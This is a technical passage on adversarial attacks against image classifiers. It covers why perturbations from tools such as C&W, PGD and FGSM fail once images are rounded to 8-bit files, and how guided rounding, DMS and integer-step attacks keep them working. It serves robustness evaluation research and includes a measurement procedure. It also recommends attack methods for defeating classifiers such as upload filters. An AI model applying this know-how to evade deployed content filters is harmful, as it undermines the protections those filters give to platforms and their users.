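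Rounding down could have increased the losses throughout the table. In the journal version, Bu and colleagues write that the default conversion rounds each number down. This darkens the image by half a grey level on average and can change a value by almost a full level. However, their earlier appendix puts the largest conversion error at about 0.5 for nearly all the tools, which fits rounding to the nearest whole number. If some tools do round down, ordinary rounding would reduce their loss.

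### How a final search undid BIM

A default setting can determine whether an attack survives saving. Bu and colleagues reran BIM and MBIM with the same parameters in Foolbox, a library of attacks. The version they tested ran a binary search by default after the attack succeeded, and with that search the gap for both attacks rose from 0% to 90%.

The search looks for the point where the label changes on the straight line between the original image x and the adversarial image z. Each candidate has the form

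x + t · (z − x), with t between 0 and 1

The library first tries t = ½. If that image still fools the model, the library tries a smaller t, and if not, a larger one. After a few steps, it has an image only just past the boundary. Suppose the search ends at t = 0.3. Changes of 1, 2 and 3 grey levels in z have then become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and saving the image rounds them to 0, 1 and 1.

The search leaves pixel values that are no longer whole numbers and removes the margin past the decision boundary, either of which could have protected the image from rounding. It is useful for measuring how far an image lies from the boundary, since it reports a smaller perturbation, but it discards an image that would have still worked when saved to a file.

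Bu and colleagues cite user complaints about saving images with Foolbox, DeepXplore and CleverHans, another attack library. The Foolbox result suggests that the name of the attack isn't enough to predict how much success is lost when the image is saved. Two people can run BIM with the same budget and step size and get post-save success rates of 100% and 10%, depending on which package they installed.

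### How much weight the figures can bear

With 100 images per attack, the large differences in the table are real, but the small ones may be due to chance. If the images are treated as a random sample, 10 survivors out of 100 are compatible with a true survival rate between about 6% and 17%, and 53 survivors with a rate between about 43% and 62%. BIM's perfect score could plausibly occur even if its true loss were 2% or 3%. The stronger evidence that BIM loses nothing is that its pixel values are already whole numbers, which rounding doesn't change.

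The table also can't be used to rank the attacks, because the tools differed in the model they attacked (Inception v3, VGG or ResNet), in their budgets, and in whether the attack was targeted. Bu and colleagues warn that comparisons between the tools may be unfair and say that their results don't invalidate the methods. Their further tests, all on Inception v3, show how much the results depend on the setting. They capped every change at 10 grey levels and, for targeted attacks, chose the label that the model ranked eleventh.

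| Attack, with changes capped at 10 grey levels | Untargeted: before → after | Targeted: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 100% → 68% | 100% → 24% |
| NES-PGD | 100% → 77% | 100% → 47% |
| GenAttack | 100% → 93% | 100% → 84% |

Bu and colleagues' version of C&W in this table limits the largest change to any pixel value instead of the Euclidean distance, which helps explain why its result differs from the 10% in the main audit. In all three rows, targeted attacks lose more success than untargeted ones. One likely reason is that rounding can push an image into a label that is neither the original nor the target, which counts as a failure only for a targeted attack.

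Bonnet and colleagues tested more images, the 1,000 pictures from the 2017 NIPS contest. They attacked ResNet-18 with FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, the Euclidean form of PGD, and C&W. For the first three, they tried many parameter values on each image and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. C&W looks for a small perturbation by design. They report that plain rounding "completely spoils these attacks". Heavy losses were almost inevitable, because their procedure selects perturbations that barely fool the network. It is a good model of an attacker who wants the faintest possible perturbation and does not account for the file format. An attacker willing to change pixels by a few more grey levels would lose far fewer images.

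The classifiers in both studies are old (Inception v3, VGG and the ResNets date from 2014 to 2016), and almost all were undefended. Rounding works the same way for any model that reads 8-bit files, but the loss of attack success could be considerably larger or smaller on a current model, because it depends on how large a perturbation is needed to fool the model and how its decision boundary curves.

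### What later benchmarks leave open

The problem persisted after the audit, and *DMS* (2024) proposes extra steps after an attack to prevent failures caused by this loss of precision. But the audit covers tools from 2019, so its figures don't show how the libraries and benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 count a success. Newer libraries may have different defaults, and a newer benchmark may still use an old one.

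AttackBench compares attacks by the smallest perturbation with which each one works. Any ranking on that basis favours attacks that stop at the decision boundary. Unless the benchmark also tests the rounded image, the top-ranked attacks will tend to lose the most success when their output is saved. This does not matter for measuring the distance to the boundary among real-valued images, but it does when a reader uses the ranking to judge which attack would work best on an upload filter.

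Benchmarks with a fixed perturbation budget should lose fewer successes to rounding. An attack that uses its whole budget to raise the loss usually crosses the decision boundary by a wide margin, so small rounding errors rarely matter. This doesn't hold for an attack that returns the first image that works, as a black-box tool does to save queries. NES-PGD lost 47% of its successes and Bandits lost 88%, even though both had a budget of 0.05 of the pixel range, or 12.75 grey levels.

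A published success rate doesn't show whether the attack was tested on the floating-point array or the saved file. Readers can find out from the method description or the evaluation code by checking whether rounding happens before or after the label comparison. If neither source makes this clear, it is safer to assume that the rate applies to real-valued images.

### How to measure the loss

Bu and colleagues recommend measuring success on images with whole-number pixel values. A full test also needs to account for errors that software can introduce when it writes or reloads the file. The following procedure does both.

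1. Choose N images that the complete system classifies correctly when it loads them from their files. Save an unaltered copy of each one and load it back. If any pixel value or label changes, the fault lies in the saving code and has nothing to do with the attack.

2. Run the attack and record the label of each floating-point result. Note the settings, including the rule for stopping and any search that the library performs afterwards.

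3. Convert the result to the 0–255 scale, clip it to that range, round to the nearest whole number and only then change the data type to 8-bit integers. Many programming languages drop the fraction when they convert a number to an integer, so a value that floating-point arithmetic has turned into 127.99999 would become 127. Without clipping, a value of 256 can wrap around to 0.

4. Write the image as a PNG and load it with the software that the target system uses, including its own resizing and normalisation. If the real system accepts only JPEG, test that format as well and report it separately.

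5. Compute the label again from the loaded file. For a targeted attack, count a success only if the model returns the chosen label. Recording the margin at this point is cheap and shows how close the surviving images are to failing.

6. Measure the distortion and the largest change from the file too. Rounding can push an image over its budget. With a limit of 12.75 grey levels, a change at the limit becomes 13. Either choose a whole-number budget or reject the images that exceed it.

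7. Report the success rate before and after saving, both as shares of the same N images, along with the number of images.

It also helps to count separately the attacks that stop working when the image is saved and those that start working. A few may fail as arrays but succeed as files, because rounding can enlarge a perturbation, as it does for FGSM with a budget of 0.6 grey levels. If 20 attacks stop working and 5 others start, the difference between the overall success rates reflects only the net loss of 15.

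A single success rate has little meaning for minimum-distortion attacks, since they nearly always succeed if allowed a large enough perturbation. Bonnet and colleagues instead plot, for every distortion d, the share of all images on which the attack succeeds with a distortion below d. Drawing this curve once for the arrays and once for the saved files shows how much success the attack loses when the images are saved. If the second curve lies to the right of the first, the attack still works on files but needs a larger perturbation. If it levels off lower down, the attack never produced a working file for some images.

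## Choosing which way to round each pixel after an attack

Nearest rounding depends only on the size of each change, so it discards every change below half a grey level, including those that most affect the model's output. An attacker who controls the rounding can move some of those values by a full level and leave the others at their original values. Several methods do this as a separate step after the attack, so they work with existing attack software.

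### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 268,203 colour values in an Inception-sized image, with weights that differ in sign but all have the same size, m. An attack that moves every value by 0.3 grey levels in the harmful direction changes the score by 0.3 × 268,203 × m, which we assume is enough to change the classifier's answer. Rounding to the nearest level restores every original value and therefore the original score. Moving only 30% of the values, or 80,461 of them, by one full level in the harmful direction changes the score by the same amount as the attack and produces a valid 8-bit image.

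The new image is further from the original than the real-valued attack is. Its squared distortion averages 0.3 × 1² = 0.3 per value, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for the real-valued attack, so the root-mean-square distortion rises from 0.30 to √0.3, or 0.55 grey levels. No other point on the pixel grid fools this model with less distortion, because changing a value by two levels instead of one doubles the effect on the score but quadruples the squared distortion. Many grid points fool it with the same distortion. Since the weights are equal, any 30% of the values can be changed, and the number of ways to choose them has about 71,000 digits. The grid point nearest to the real-valued attack is the original image, which doesn't fool the model, but many nearby grid points do.

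Restricting an image to 8-bit values increases the distortion by a larger factor when the real-valued perturbation is smaller. If the classifier's answer flips when each value changes by *a* grey levels, with *a* below 1, the best 8-bit image has a distortion of √*a*. At *a* = 0.05, that is 0.22, more than four times the distortion of the real-valued attack.

Conversion adds less distortion when the weights are unequal, because the attacker can move the values that affect the score most. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution and the smallest real-valued attack has a distortion of 0.30. Moving the 16% of values with the largest weights by one level then flips the answer, at a distortion of 0.40. The attacker doesn't need a special rounding method for this, because enlarging the perturbation by about 19% and rounding to the nearest whole number moves the same 16% of values. With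 equal weights, enlarging the perturbation adds unnecessary distortion, because nearest rounding moves either none of the values or all of them, as it does with FGSM.

Rounding at random is another option. If a change of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, the expected effect on a linear score is the same as before rounding. With normally distributed weights, though, random rounding gives a distortion of about 0.49 instead of 0.40, because it changes some values that hardly affect the score.

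Choosing the changes carefully also helped in a comparison from malware detection, where each feature of a program is 0 or 1, so rounding is much coarser than for an image. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) compares three ways of converting an attack's real-valued output to 0s and 1s. On σ-zero, an attack that alters as few features as possible, random rounding did worst and a prioritised method that limits the number of changed features did best. With all three methods, conversion reduced success noticeably more for the Euclidean C&W attack, which spreads small changes over many features. This difference is consistent with the linear example, in which conversion weakens small, evenly spread changes the most.

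### Repairing the image one value at a time

Carlini and Wagner published the earliest of these repairs for image attacks. They round the attack's result to the nearest whole numbers and check whether it still works. If it doesn't, they run a greedy search over whole-number pixel values, changing one value at a time and taking whichever step looks best at the moment. The search could get stuck because it doesn't plan ahead, but they report that it never failed for any of their attacks.

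Carlini and Wagner describe the search in one sentence and give no running time, but the normal model allows a rough estimate of the work involved. At their attack's typical distortion of 0.16 grey levels on ImageNet, nearest rounding leaves about 480 values changed, while restoring the attack's whole effect would require about 19,600 changed values in total. A search that moves one value by one level at a time would therefore need about 19,000 steps. Computing a new gradient at each step would add a large but not unreasonable amount of work, since Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of the constant c when they compared loss functions on MNIST.

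On MNIST, the version of the search that Bu and colleagues obtained from Carlini substantially raised the success rate after conversion without increasing the distortion. They recommend it for attacks whose settings can't keep the pixel values as whole numbers. They note that it is hard to add to a black-box attack because it uses the target network's gradients so often. Without gradients, finding the single best change would require trying each of the 268,203 values in both directions, which takes more than half a million queries for one step.

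### Trading distortion against the model's loss

Bonnet and colleagues choose the direction of rounding for all the values together, rather than repairing an image after it has been rounded. Their 2020 method runs after any white-box attack and rounds each value to the whole number just below or just above it. If the attack has moved a value from 128 to 128.3, it can become 128 or 129. With n values, this leaves almost 2ⁿ possible images, far too many to test.

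They compare the images on two quantities. The first, D, is the squared distance from the original:

D = Σ (u + q)²

Here u is the attack's change to a value and q is the rounding error, as before. The second quantity, written L_Q here, is the model's probability for the correct label minus its probability for the wrong label that the attack was heading towards. L_Q has the opposite sign to the score difference L in the earlier discussion of rounding, so an image with L_Q below zero fools the model. The method looks for the rounding errors that minimise

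D + λ · L_Q

The number λ sets how much the loss counts relative to distortion. At λ = 0, only distortion counts, so every value rounds towards the original and any change smaller than a full grey level disappears. When λ is very large, only the loss counts, and every value rounds in whichever direction should make the attack stronger.

To avoid testing every combination, Bonnet and colleagues replace L_Q by its linear approximation. Let g be the entry of its gradient for one colour value, computed at the image that the attack produced. A negative g means that raising the value helps the attack. The objective is now a sum with a separate term for each value:

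(u + q)² + λ · g · q

Each term has only two options to compare. Write ⌈u⌉ for the upper one. Going from ⌈u⌉ − 1 to ⌈u⌉ adds 2⌈u⌉ − 1 to the squared distortion and λg to the weighted loss, so the value should round up if the total is zero or less:

round up if λg ≤ 1 − 2⌈u⌉, and down otherwise

For u = 0.3, the upper option is 1 and the right-hand side is −1, so the value rounds up only if g ≤ −1/λ. With λ = 500, the gradient entry must be −0.002 or lower. Rounding u = 2.3 up to 3 instead of down to 2 would need a gradient five times as steep, because it adds 5 to the squared distortion rather than 1.

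This rule does not use the fractional part of u. Changes of 0.01 and 0.99 can each be rounded to 0 or 1, and the method chooses in the same way for both. The attack supplies only the two whole numbers to choose between and the point at which to compute the gradient.

Some values need no trade-off. If u = 0.3 and g is positive, rounding down to 0 lowers both the distortion and the loss, so the value goes to 0 whatever λ is. For each of the remaining values, there is a particular λ at which the decision switches:

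r = (1 − 2⌈u⌉) / g

Values with a small r give a large reduction in loss for little extra distortion, so they move away from the original first as λ rises. The paper restates the rule as "round up if r is greater than λ", but this is correct only where g is positive. Where g is negative, the inequality reverses. The table shows worked examples for five invented values with λ = 600.

| Attack's change u | Gradient g | Options | Switches at λ = | Nearest rounding | Guided rounding, λ = 600 |
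|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.004 | 0 or 1 | 250 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.6 | 0.001 | −1 or 0 | 1,000 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.002 | 0 or 1 | never | 1 | 0 |
| 2.3 | −0.010 | 2 or 3 | 500 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | −0.0005 | 0 or 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods round only the last value the same way. According to the linear estimate, nearest rounding raises the loss by 0.004, which weakens the attack, while guided rounding lowers it by 0.011. However, guided rounding produces a squared distortion of 10, compared with 6 for nearest rounding.

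### Finding the right λ

The best λ is the smallest one for which the rounded image fools the model. To find it, Bonnet and colleagues sort the values by r and run a binary search. They set λ to the middle r in the list, round the image accordingly and run the classifier on it. If the image fools the model, they try a smaller λ, and if not, a larger one. About three quarters of the values take part in the trade-off, which is about 200,000 for an Inception-sized image, so the search takes about 18 steps. In their ImageNet tests, it never needed more than 18 runs of the classifier.

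The method computes the gradient once, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the classifier on an image). In total, the method takes the equivalent of about 20 forward passes. An attack limited to 100 gradient computations takes the equivalent of about 200 forward passes, so choosing the rounding adds roughly a tenth to the attack's compute.

Because the search runs the real classifier, errors in the linear approximation affect only the order in which values move. But a binary search relies on the loss continuing to fall as λ rises. If the true loss goes up and down instead, the search can still return a working image, but perhaps not the one with the least distortion.

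The search also ends just past the decision boundary. As with BIM, the image stays adversarial if the attacker saves it as a PNG, because its pixel values are already whole numbers. For images that will undergo further changes, Bonnet and colleagues note that the search can leave a margin by requiring L_Q to fall below some negative number instead of zero.

### Results on ImageNet classifiers

Bonnet and colleagues tested the method and nearest rounding on the same 1,000 contest images, using the same four attacks (FGSM, iterated FGSM, PGD and C&W). They attacked ResNet-18, which classified 84.1% of the unaltered images correctly, an ordinary ResNet-50 (92.7%), and a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples (69.1%).

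On ResNet-18, guided rounding restored nearly all the success that nearest rounding had destroyed. With guided rounding, FGSM even beat its unrounded version by 10 percentage points at a distortion of 0.4 grey levels, and its success rate levelled off at a higher value. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, even where the change barely matters, and guided rounding can undo the unhelpful changes. The other three attacks use their distortion more efficiently, so they have less to gain, and they did slightly worse with guided rounding than without any rounding. Guided rounding also left only tiny differences between the attacks.

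The results on the ordinary ResNet-50 were similar. Unrounded FGSM needed a step of more than one grey level to fool the network on 90% of the images, while FGSM with guided rounding passed 90% at a distortion of 0.5. Against the adversarially trained network, guided rounding matched or improved on the unrounded iterated FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks, although all the attacks needed far larger perturbations than on the ordinary network.

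FGSM's curve on the trained network rose in jumps because guided rounding has the same two options at any step size between two consecutive whole numbers. At both 4.2 and 4.8, for example, it can change a pixel by either 4 or 5. At a whole-number step size, no pixel needs rounding, so the result is identical to the unrounded attack's.

Bonnet and colleagues also counted how many values each part of the rule determined. With PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50, rounding could lower both distortion and loss for 26.5% of the values. The method accepted extra distortion for only another 3.7%, compared with 16.7% on the adversarially trained network. Preserving an attack on an ordinary network therefore requires extra distortion in few values. This agrees reasonably well with the normal model, which predicts that a few per cent of values must change for such small perturbations.

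When the four example pictures discussed earlier were rounded to the nearest values, seven of the eight resulting images regained their correct labels. After guided rounding, all four pictures fooled both versions of ResNet-50. The table compares their distortions in grey levels.

| Picture | Ordinary ResNet-50: nearest → guided | Adversarially trained ResNet-50: nearest → guided |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23 → 0.32 | 7.16 → 6.91 |
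| Baseball | 0.31 → 0.51 | 9.84 → 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.33 → 0.42 | 9.09 → 8.79 |
| School bus | 0.33 → 0.45 | 12.06 → 11.82 |

On the ordinary network, the distortion had to rise because nearest rounding had erased much of the perturbation, and guided rounding had to restore an equivalent in steps of a full grey level. The comparison slightly overstates the increase, at least for the street sign, because rounding had already shrunk the perturbation. Under the normal model, the real-valued perturbation would have had a distortion of about 0.26.

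The distortion decreased for the adversarially trained network because most changes there are several grey levels. Rounding a large change towards the original removes half a grey level on average and barely weakens the attack. Rounding every value in the street-sign picture this way would reduce its distortion from 7.16 to about 6.8. The reported distortion is 6.91, so the method probably rounded most values towards the original and the rest away from it to strengthen the attack.

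Later in 2020, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas) used the earlier method as a baseline on another 1,000 ImageNet images, this time 224 by 224 pixels. PGD with guided rounding fooled ResNet-50 on 97.2% of the images it had classified correctly, at an average distortion of 0.21 grey levels. On EfficientNet-b0, then a recent classifier, the success rate was 88.0% at a distortion of about 0.22. A version of EfficientNet trained with adversarial examples was harder to fool, with a success rate of 71.8% at a distortion of 0.29. These results don't include success rates before rounding, so PGD may have already failed on some of the images before they were rounded.

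The same paper extends the rounding rule in two ways. It allows more than two candidate whole numbers for each value, and it replaces squared distortion with cost functions from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images, so that changes go where they are harder to detect. Doubling the options from two to four raised the success rate by less than one percentage point for every cost function, which suggests that two options per value are usually enough to keep an attack working. It also increased the distortion, for example from 168 to 232 in Euclidean length for one cost function on EfficientNet, because this version minimises detectability instead of distance.

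When the cost of a change is its square divided by a local variance σ², the best whole-number change has a simple form:

−λgσ²/2, rounded to the nearest whole number and limited to the allowed range

The paper has the opposite sign because a sign changes between two of its equations. If σ is the same for every value and the range is unlimited, this is equivalent to scaling up the gradient and rounding it to the nearest whole number. The result does not depend on the attack's perturbation. So in a linear model, rounding to the nearest whole number is the right operation, and the mistake is applying it to a perturbation that is too small.

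### Does an 8-bit image have to be more distorted?

In a 2022 follow-up, Bonnet and colleagues extended the method to any white-box attack on any model, and found that using whole pixel values added no distortion. The extended method minimises the rounding error while ensuring that the image still fools the model, and it includes a search for λ intended to raise the success rate. The follow-up also covers the rounding inside JPEG files, which raises separate problems.

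The finding about distortion can't be true of every image. In the linear example with equal weights, the best possible 8-bit image has a distortion of 0.55, compared with 0.30 for the real-valued attack. The 2020 pictures on the ordinary ResNet-50 also became more distorted. But practical attacks don't find the smallest possible perturbation. They include changes that contribute little to the result, and a good rounding method can remove them. This may reduce distortion by as much as rounding to whole numbers increases it, and for a crude attack such as FGSM the reduction can be larger. The 2022 conclusion is best read as a finding about the attacks that Bonnet and colleagues tested. It implies that an attacker with white-box access to those classifiers gains little from fractional pixel values.

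### Rounding every value along the gradient

*DMS* (Do More Steps) proposes a simpler first step. It computes the gradient of the attack's loss at the finished image, where a higher loss means a stronger attack. It then rounds each fractional value up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative. Bonnet and colleagues tested the same rule in 2020 as the extreme case of their method, where λ is infinite, but *DMS* presents the idea as new and does not cite them.

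If the image still fails, *DMS* adds a second step based on integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input value contributes to a model's output. For each value, the method averages the gradient along a straight line between two images and multiplies that average by the difference in that value between the two images.

1. It creates a second image in which every value is one grey level higher and calculates each value's contribution along the line between the two images.
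2. It raises the 20% of values with the highest contributions by one grey level.
3. It repeats the calculation with an image one grey level lower, and lowers the top 20% by one grey level.
4. It clips all the values to the range from 0 to 255.

The gradient averaged over a full grey level predicts the effect of a full step better than the gradient at a single point, at least when the loss curves sharply. The 20% share is adjustable.

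The tests used 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On CIFAR-100 with Inception-v3, only 24.08% of C&W images still fooled the model after nearest rounding. Rounding along the gradient raised this to 99.16%, and the second step raised it to 99.26%. On ImageNet, the pattern was the same for C&W, but success rates fell much less for two fixed-budget attacks, PGD and the iterated form of FGSM.

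| Attack | Network | Truncation | Nearest | Always up | Along the gradient | Full DMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | Inception-v3 | 82.00% | 24.59% | 81.37% | 96.32% | 97.59% |
| C&W | ResNet-50 | 78.95% | 27.21% | 79.20% | 96.53% | 98.07% |
| C&W | VGG16-BN | 75.32% | 33.71% | 74.05% | 92.67% | 95.49% |
| Iterated FGSM | Inception-v3 | 90.87% | 86.19% | 89.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Iterated FGSM | ResNet-50 | 89.60% | 87.80% | 88.58% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
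| Iterated FGSM | VGG16-BN | 89.00% | 90.83% | 87.73% | 99.72% | 99.72% |
| PGD | Inception-v3 | 96.07% | 96.07% | 95.82% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 96.79% | 96.66% | 96.41% | 99.61% | 100% |
| PGD | VGG16-BN | 95.77% | 95.49% | 95.35% | 99.29% | 99.86% |

The second step adds at most three percentage points to the success rate, and only where the first leaves a noticeable share of failures. *DMS* also varied C&W's limit on the perturbation, using VGG16-BN on CIFAR-100. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 5 increased the success rate from 16.93% to 39.63% with nearest rounding and from 82.80% to 99.44% with full DMS. The gain with nearest rounding was limited, probably because C&W still keeps the perturbation small. A higher learning rate, which makes C&W take coarser steps, also raised the success rate with nearest rounding, but only to about 40%.

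### Why truncation beat nearest rounding

Truncation kept about 80% of the C&W successes on ImageNet, against less than 34% for nearest rounding, because it enlarges small decreases to a full grey level. Suppose that in the linear example the attack raises half of the values by 0.3 grey levels and lowers the other half by 0.3. Truncation returns the raised values to their original levels and moves the lowered values a full grey level in the harmful direction. The score changes by 0.5 × n × m, well above the 0.3 × n × m that the attack needed. Rounding every fractional value up enlarges small increases in the same way, so its results are close to those for truncation.

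Truncation thus preserves the attack's success by enlarging the perturbation. In this example, the distortion rises from 0.30 to 0.71, while the best 8-bit image has a distortion of 0.55. Truncation loses its advantage for larger perturbations, because neither method can erase much of them, and the two methods perform about equally for PGD in the table.

*DMS* offers some evidence about how the tools in Bu and colleagues' audit converted their images, which is uncertain. In that audit, C&W kept 10% of its successes on Inception v3, much closer to the 24.59% that *DMS* reports for nearest rounding than to the 82.00% for truncation. The settings differ, but the comparison suggests that the audited tool rounded to the nearest whole number. The *DMS* figures also show that replacing truncation with nearest rounding can make an attack with very small perturbations lose more of its successes.

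The same caution applies to gradient rounding. *DMS* reports success rates without the matching distortions from the original, so its figures don't show how much of the gain comes from a larger perturbation. When Bonnet and colleagues applied the equivalent rule to FGSM with steps below one grey level, the distortion was around 0.7, whatever the step size. About half of the values returned to their originals, although the researchers had expected nearly all of them to move by a full grey level. This means that, for those that returned, the gradient at the altered image had the opposite sign to the gradient at the original. For PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50, their counts imply that about 74% of the values would move, for a distortion of nearly 0.9. Guided rounding with the smallest working λ moved only 3.7% of the values outwards, for a distortion of about 0.2.

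*DMS* measures "precision loss", the average difference between an image before and after rounding, and reports that its methods have the smallest. But their loss can't be smaller than that of nearest rounding, which by definition rounds every value to the closest whole number.

*DMS* also tested transfer attacks, in which an attacker computes the perturbation on one model (the surrogate) and uses it on another. It compared full DMS with truncation, nearest rounding and rounding up. Full DMS beat the alternatives in 854 of 864 comparisons with two of the surrogates, and in 856 of 864 with two others. The average gains were only about one percentage point. These attacks use larger perturbations, so rounding hardly weakens them. Some of the gain may also come from added attack strength, since rounding along the gradient works like a further FGSM step of up to one grey level.

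### Whether the original budget still holds

An attack followed by guided rounding succeeds within a budget only if the rounded image is still within that budget. When the budget limits the largest change to ε, this depends on whether ε is a whole number of grey levels. For example, if ε = 8 and the attack has moved a value from 128 to 135.37, the value can be rounded to 135 or 136, and both are within the limit. The same is true for any value that was within the limit before rounding, so neither Bonnet and colleagues' two-option method nor the first step of *DMS* can exceed a whole-number budget.

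If the perturbation budget is not a whole number of grey levels, guided rounding can exceed it, just as nearest rounding can. If the budget is below one grey level, the original is the only 8-bit image within it, so every successful 8-bit adversarial image exceeds it. For example, FMN's ImageNet attack has a limit of about 0.1 grey levels. An 8-bit version must change at least one value by a full grey level, about ten times that limit, even if few values change and the distortion stays low.

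The second step of *DMS* can break a whole-number budget as well. It raises or lowers values by a full grey level after they have been rounded, so a change of 8 can become 9. The problem statement in *DMS* limits the distance from the original, but its published algorithms clip the result only to the range from 0 to 255. The steganographic version with four options per value can also exceed the budget by one grey level. The remedy is to clip each value to the range from x − ε to x + ε, with ε rounded down to a whole number, and then run the classifier again, because clipping may remove changes that the attack needed. The 2022 method from Bonnet and colleagues has its own way to control the largest change.

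Guided rounding can push an image over a Euclidean budget, so this budget needs a separate check. On the ordinary ResNet-50, guided rounding raised the distortion of the baseball picture from 0.31 to 0.51, so an attack that had already used its whole budget could end up well over it. An evaluator can reject images that exceed the budget, or run the attack with a smaller budget to leave room for the rounding.

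### Access, cost and distortion

All the methods that reliably recover lost attacks need the model's gradient. They differ in how often they use it and in how far the final image is from the original.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work per image | Effect on distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | None | Almost none | Shrinks very small perturbations, hardly changes large ones |
| Carlini and Wagner's greedy search | Repeated gradients | One value at a time, probably thousands of steps on ImageNet | No increase on MNIST |
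| Bonnet and colleagues' guided rounding | One gradient and the model's predictions | One gradient and up to 18 forward passes | Rises on ordinary networks, falls slightly on an adversarially trained one |
| *DMS*, first step only | One gradient | One gradient | Probably 0.7 to 0.9 grey levels for very small perturbations |
| *DMS*, both steps | Repeated gradients | Two rounds of integrated gradients when the first step fails | Can move up to 40% of the values by a further grey level |

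For an attacker who wants the faintest perturbation that still works in the saved file, guided rounding with a search for λ is the best supported of these methods. Gradient rounding is simpler and suits a fixed-budget attack with a whole-number ε, where the only goal is to do as much damage as possible within the limit. Neither comparison is direct, because *DMS* doesn't include Bonnet and colleagues' method among its baselines. The networks in both sets of experiments also date from before 2020.

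A black-box attacker can apply these methods only with a gradient taken from a substitute model or estimated from queries, and errors in that gradient would put the values in the wrong order. Keeping the image on the pixel grid during the attack is often easier. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) rounds every value to the nearest grey level after each update, and reports only slight increases in average distortion and the number of queries. Later updates can then respond to the effects of rounding, which is impossible if the image is rounded only after the attack ends.

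## Building the 8-bit constraint into the attack

In guided rounding, the attacker finishes a real-valued attack, then searches for a nearby 8-bit image that still fools the model. The attacker can also use only integer pixel values throughout the attack, or push the image far enough past the decision boundary that ordinary rounding can't move it back across.

### Steps of whole grey levels

The simplest example is BIM, an attack from Kurakin and colleagues that changes each pixel value by one grey level per step. It computes every gradient at a valid 8-bit image, unlike an attack that rounds only at the end.

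Other sign-based attacks need only small adjustments to keep pixel values whole. Bu and colleagues list PGD among the methods that can't do this under any settings, because it starts from random fractional changes. Drawing the starting changes from the whole numbers between −ε and ε, and using a whole-number step, would solve this. This fix doesn't help the Euclidean version of PGD, which scales each step by the gradient's length.

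It is easy to get the step's units wrong. Most tools set the step on the network's input scale, where one grey level is 1/255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1, and 2/255 if it runs from −1 to 1. A step of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale is therefore 2.55 grey levels, which is not a whole number.

Attacks that move in whole-number steps take little computation. BIM's rule for the number of steps requires 5 gradients for a budget of 4 grey levels and 20 for a budget of 16. When Bu and colleagues capped changes at 10 grey levels on Inception v3, BIM's saved images fooled the network in 100% of untargeted attacks and 99% of targeted ones. FGSM, which takes a single step, succeeded in 79% and 9%, respectively.

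However, BIM can't make very faint perturbations. Its first step moves every value that has a non-zero gradient by one grey level, for a distortion of about 1, roughly five times what PGD with guided rounding needed on an ordinary ResNet-50. After a second step, each value that hasn't hit a limit is either back at its original level or two levels away. The distortion can then fall below 0.2 only if fewer than 1% of the values have moved twice in the same direction. BIM therefore suits an attacker who can change each value by several grey levels and doesn't need the smallest perturbation.

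### Leaving a margin

An attacker can instead search over real numbers and make the resulting adversarial image strong enough to survive rounding. In C&W, this means raising κ, the lead in raw score that the wrong label must have, above zero.

The right κ depends on the image. Suppose the correct label leads by 10, and a real-valued attack needs a distortion of 0.1 grey levels to remove that lead. Under the linear model with normally distributed changes, the distortion must grow to 0.245 grey levels for enough of it to survive rounding. The wrong label then leads by 14.5 before the image is saved, so κ must be about 14.5. If the correct label had led by 20 and the attack still needed a distortion of 0.1, κ would have to be 29. Using one κ for a whole set of images will distort some more than necessary and fail on others.

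Bu and colleagues raised κ twice on Inception v3. After the first increase, nearly all the perturbations survived conversion, but the distortion doubled. The second increase helped only one more image and enlarged the perturbation by about half, to 0.91 grey levels. The version of C&W that limits the largest change has no κ, so this option isn't available.

### What tuning could and couldn't fix

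Bu and colleagues ran these κ tests as part of a larger study of 14 tools. These were the tools, out of 20 in their audit, for which some adversarial examples stopped working after conversion. To reduce this loss, they tried fixing the step size, enlarging the perturbation and raising the confidence. They did not modify the code, because doing so might have made a tool perform worse than its developers intended.

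| Tool | Change of settings | Success after conversion | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (MNIST) | Budget of 76 grey levels instead of 76.5 | 98.58% → 98.55% | None, and the gap disappears |
| C&W (Euclidean) | Higher κ | 10% → 99% | Distortion 0.31 → 0.62 |
| NES-PGD | Step fixed at one grey level | 47% → 73% | Queries 16,168 → 214,552 |
| DBA | Step fixed | 51% → 62% | Distortion 4.8 → 32 |
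| L-BFGS | Larger starting constant, shorter search | 77% → 79% | Distortion 1.2 → 1.7 |
| DeepFool | Larger overshoot past the boundary | 23% → 24% | Distortion 1.2 → 2.0 |
| DeepXplore | Heavier weight on disagreement between networks | 28% → 29% | Almost none |
| Bandits | Step fixed at one grey level | 12% → 11% | Almost none |
| GenAttack | Adaptive settings switched off | 56% → 46% | Queries 33,273 → 45,576 |
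| ZOO | Higher κ | 6% → 0% | No successes even before conversion |

Only FGSM avoided the problem completely. C&W, NES-PGD and DBA improved, but with trade-offs, and the other six in the table had no useful improvement. The remaining four affected tools are verification methods with no setting relevant to rounding.

Fixing the step size can make an attack less efficient, as NES-PGD shows. By default, its step can vary from 2.55 grey levels down to about 0.01, so it moves quickly at first and makes fine corrections later. With the step fixed at one grey level, it used 13 times as many queries and succeeded on only 74% of images before conversion, down from 100%. Almost all of those successes survived conversion.

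Raising DeepFool's overshoot hardly helped, which is odd because a perturbation well past the boundary should survive rounding. This is possibly because the tool applies the overshoot before it checks the label. A larger overshoot would then end the search earlier, and many images would still end up close to the boundary. Whatever the cause, a larger perturbation doesn't guarantee a larger margin, so an attacker who wants a margin should measure the scores of the finished image.

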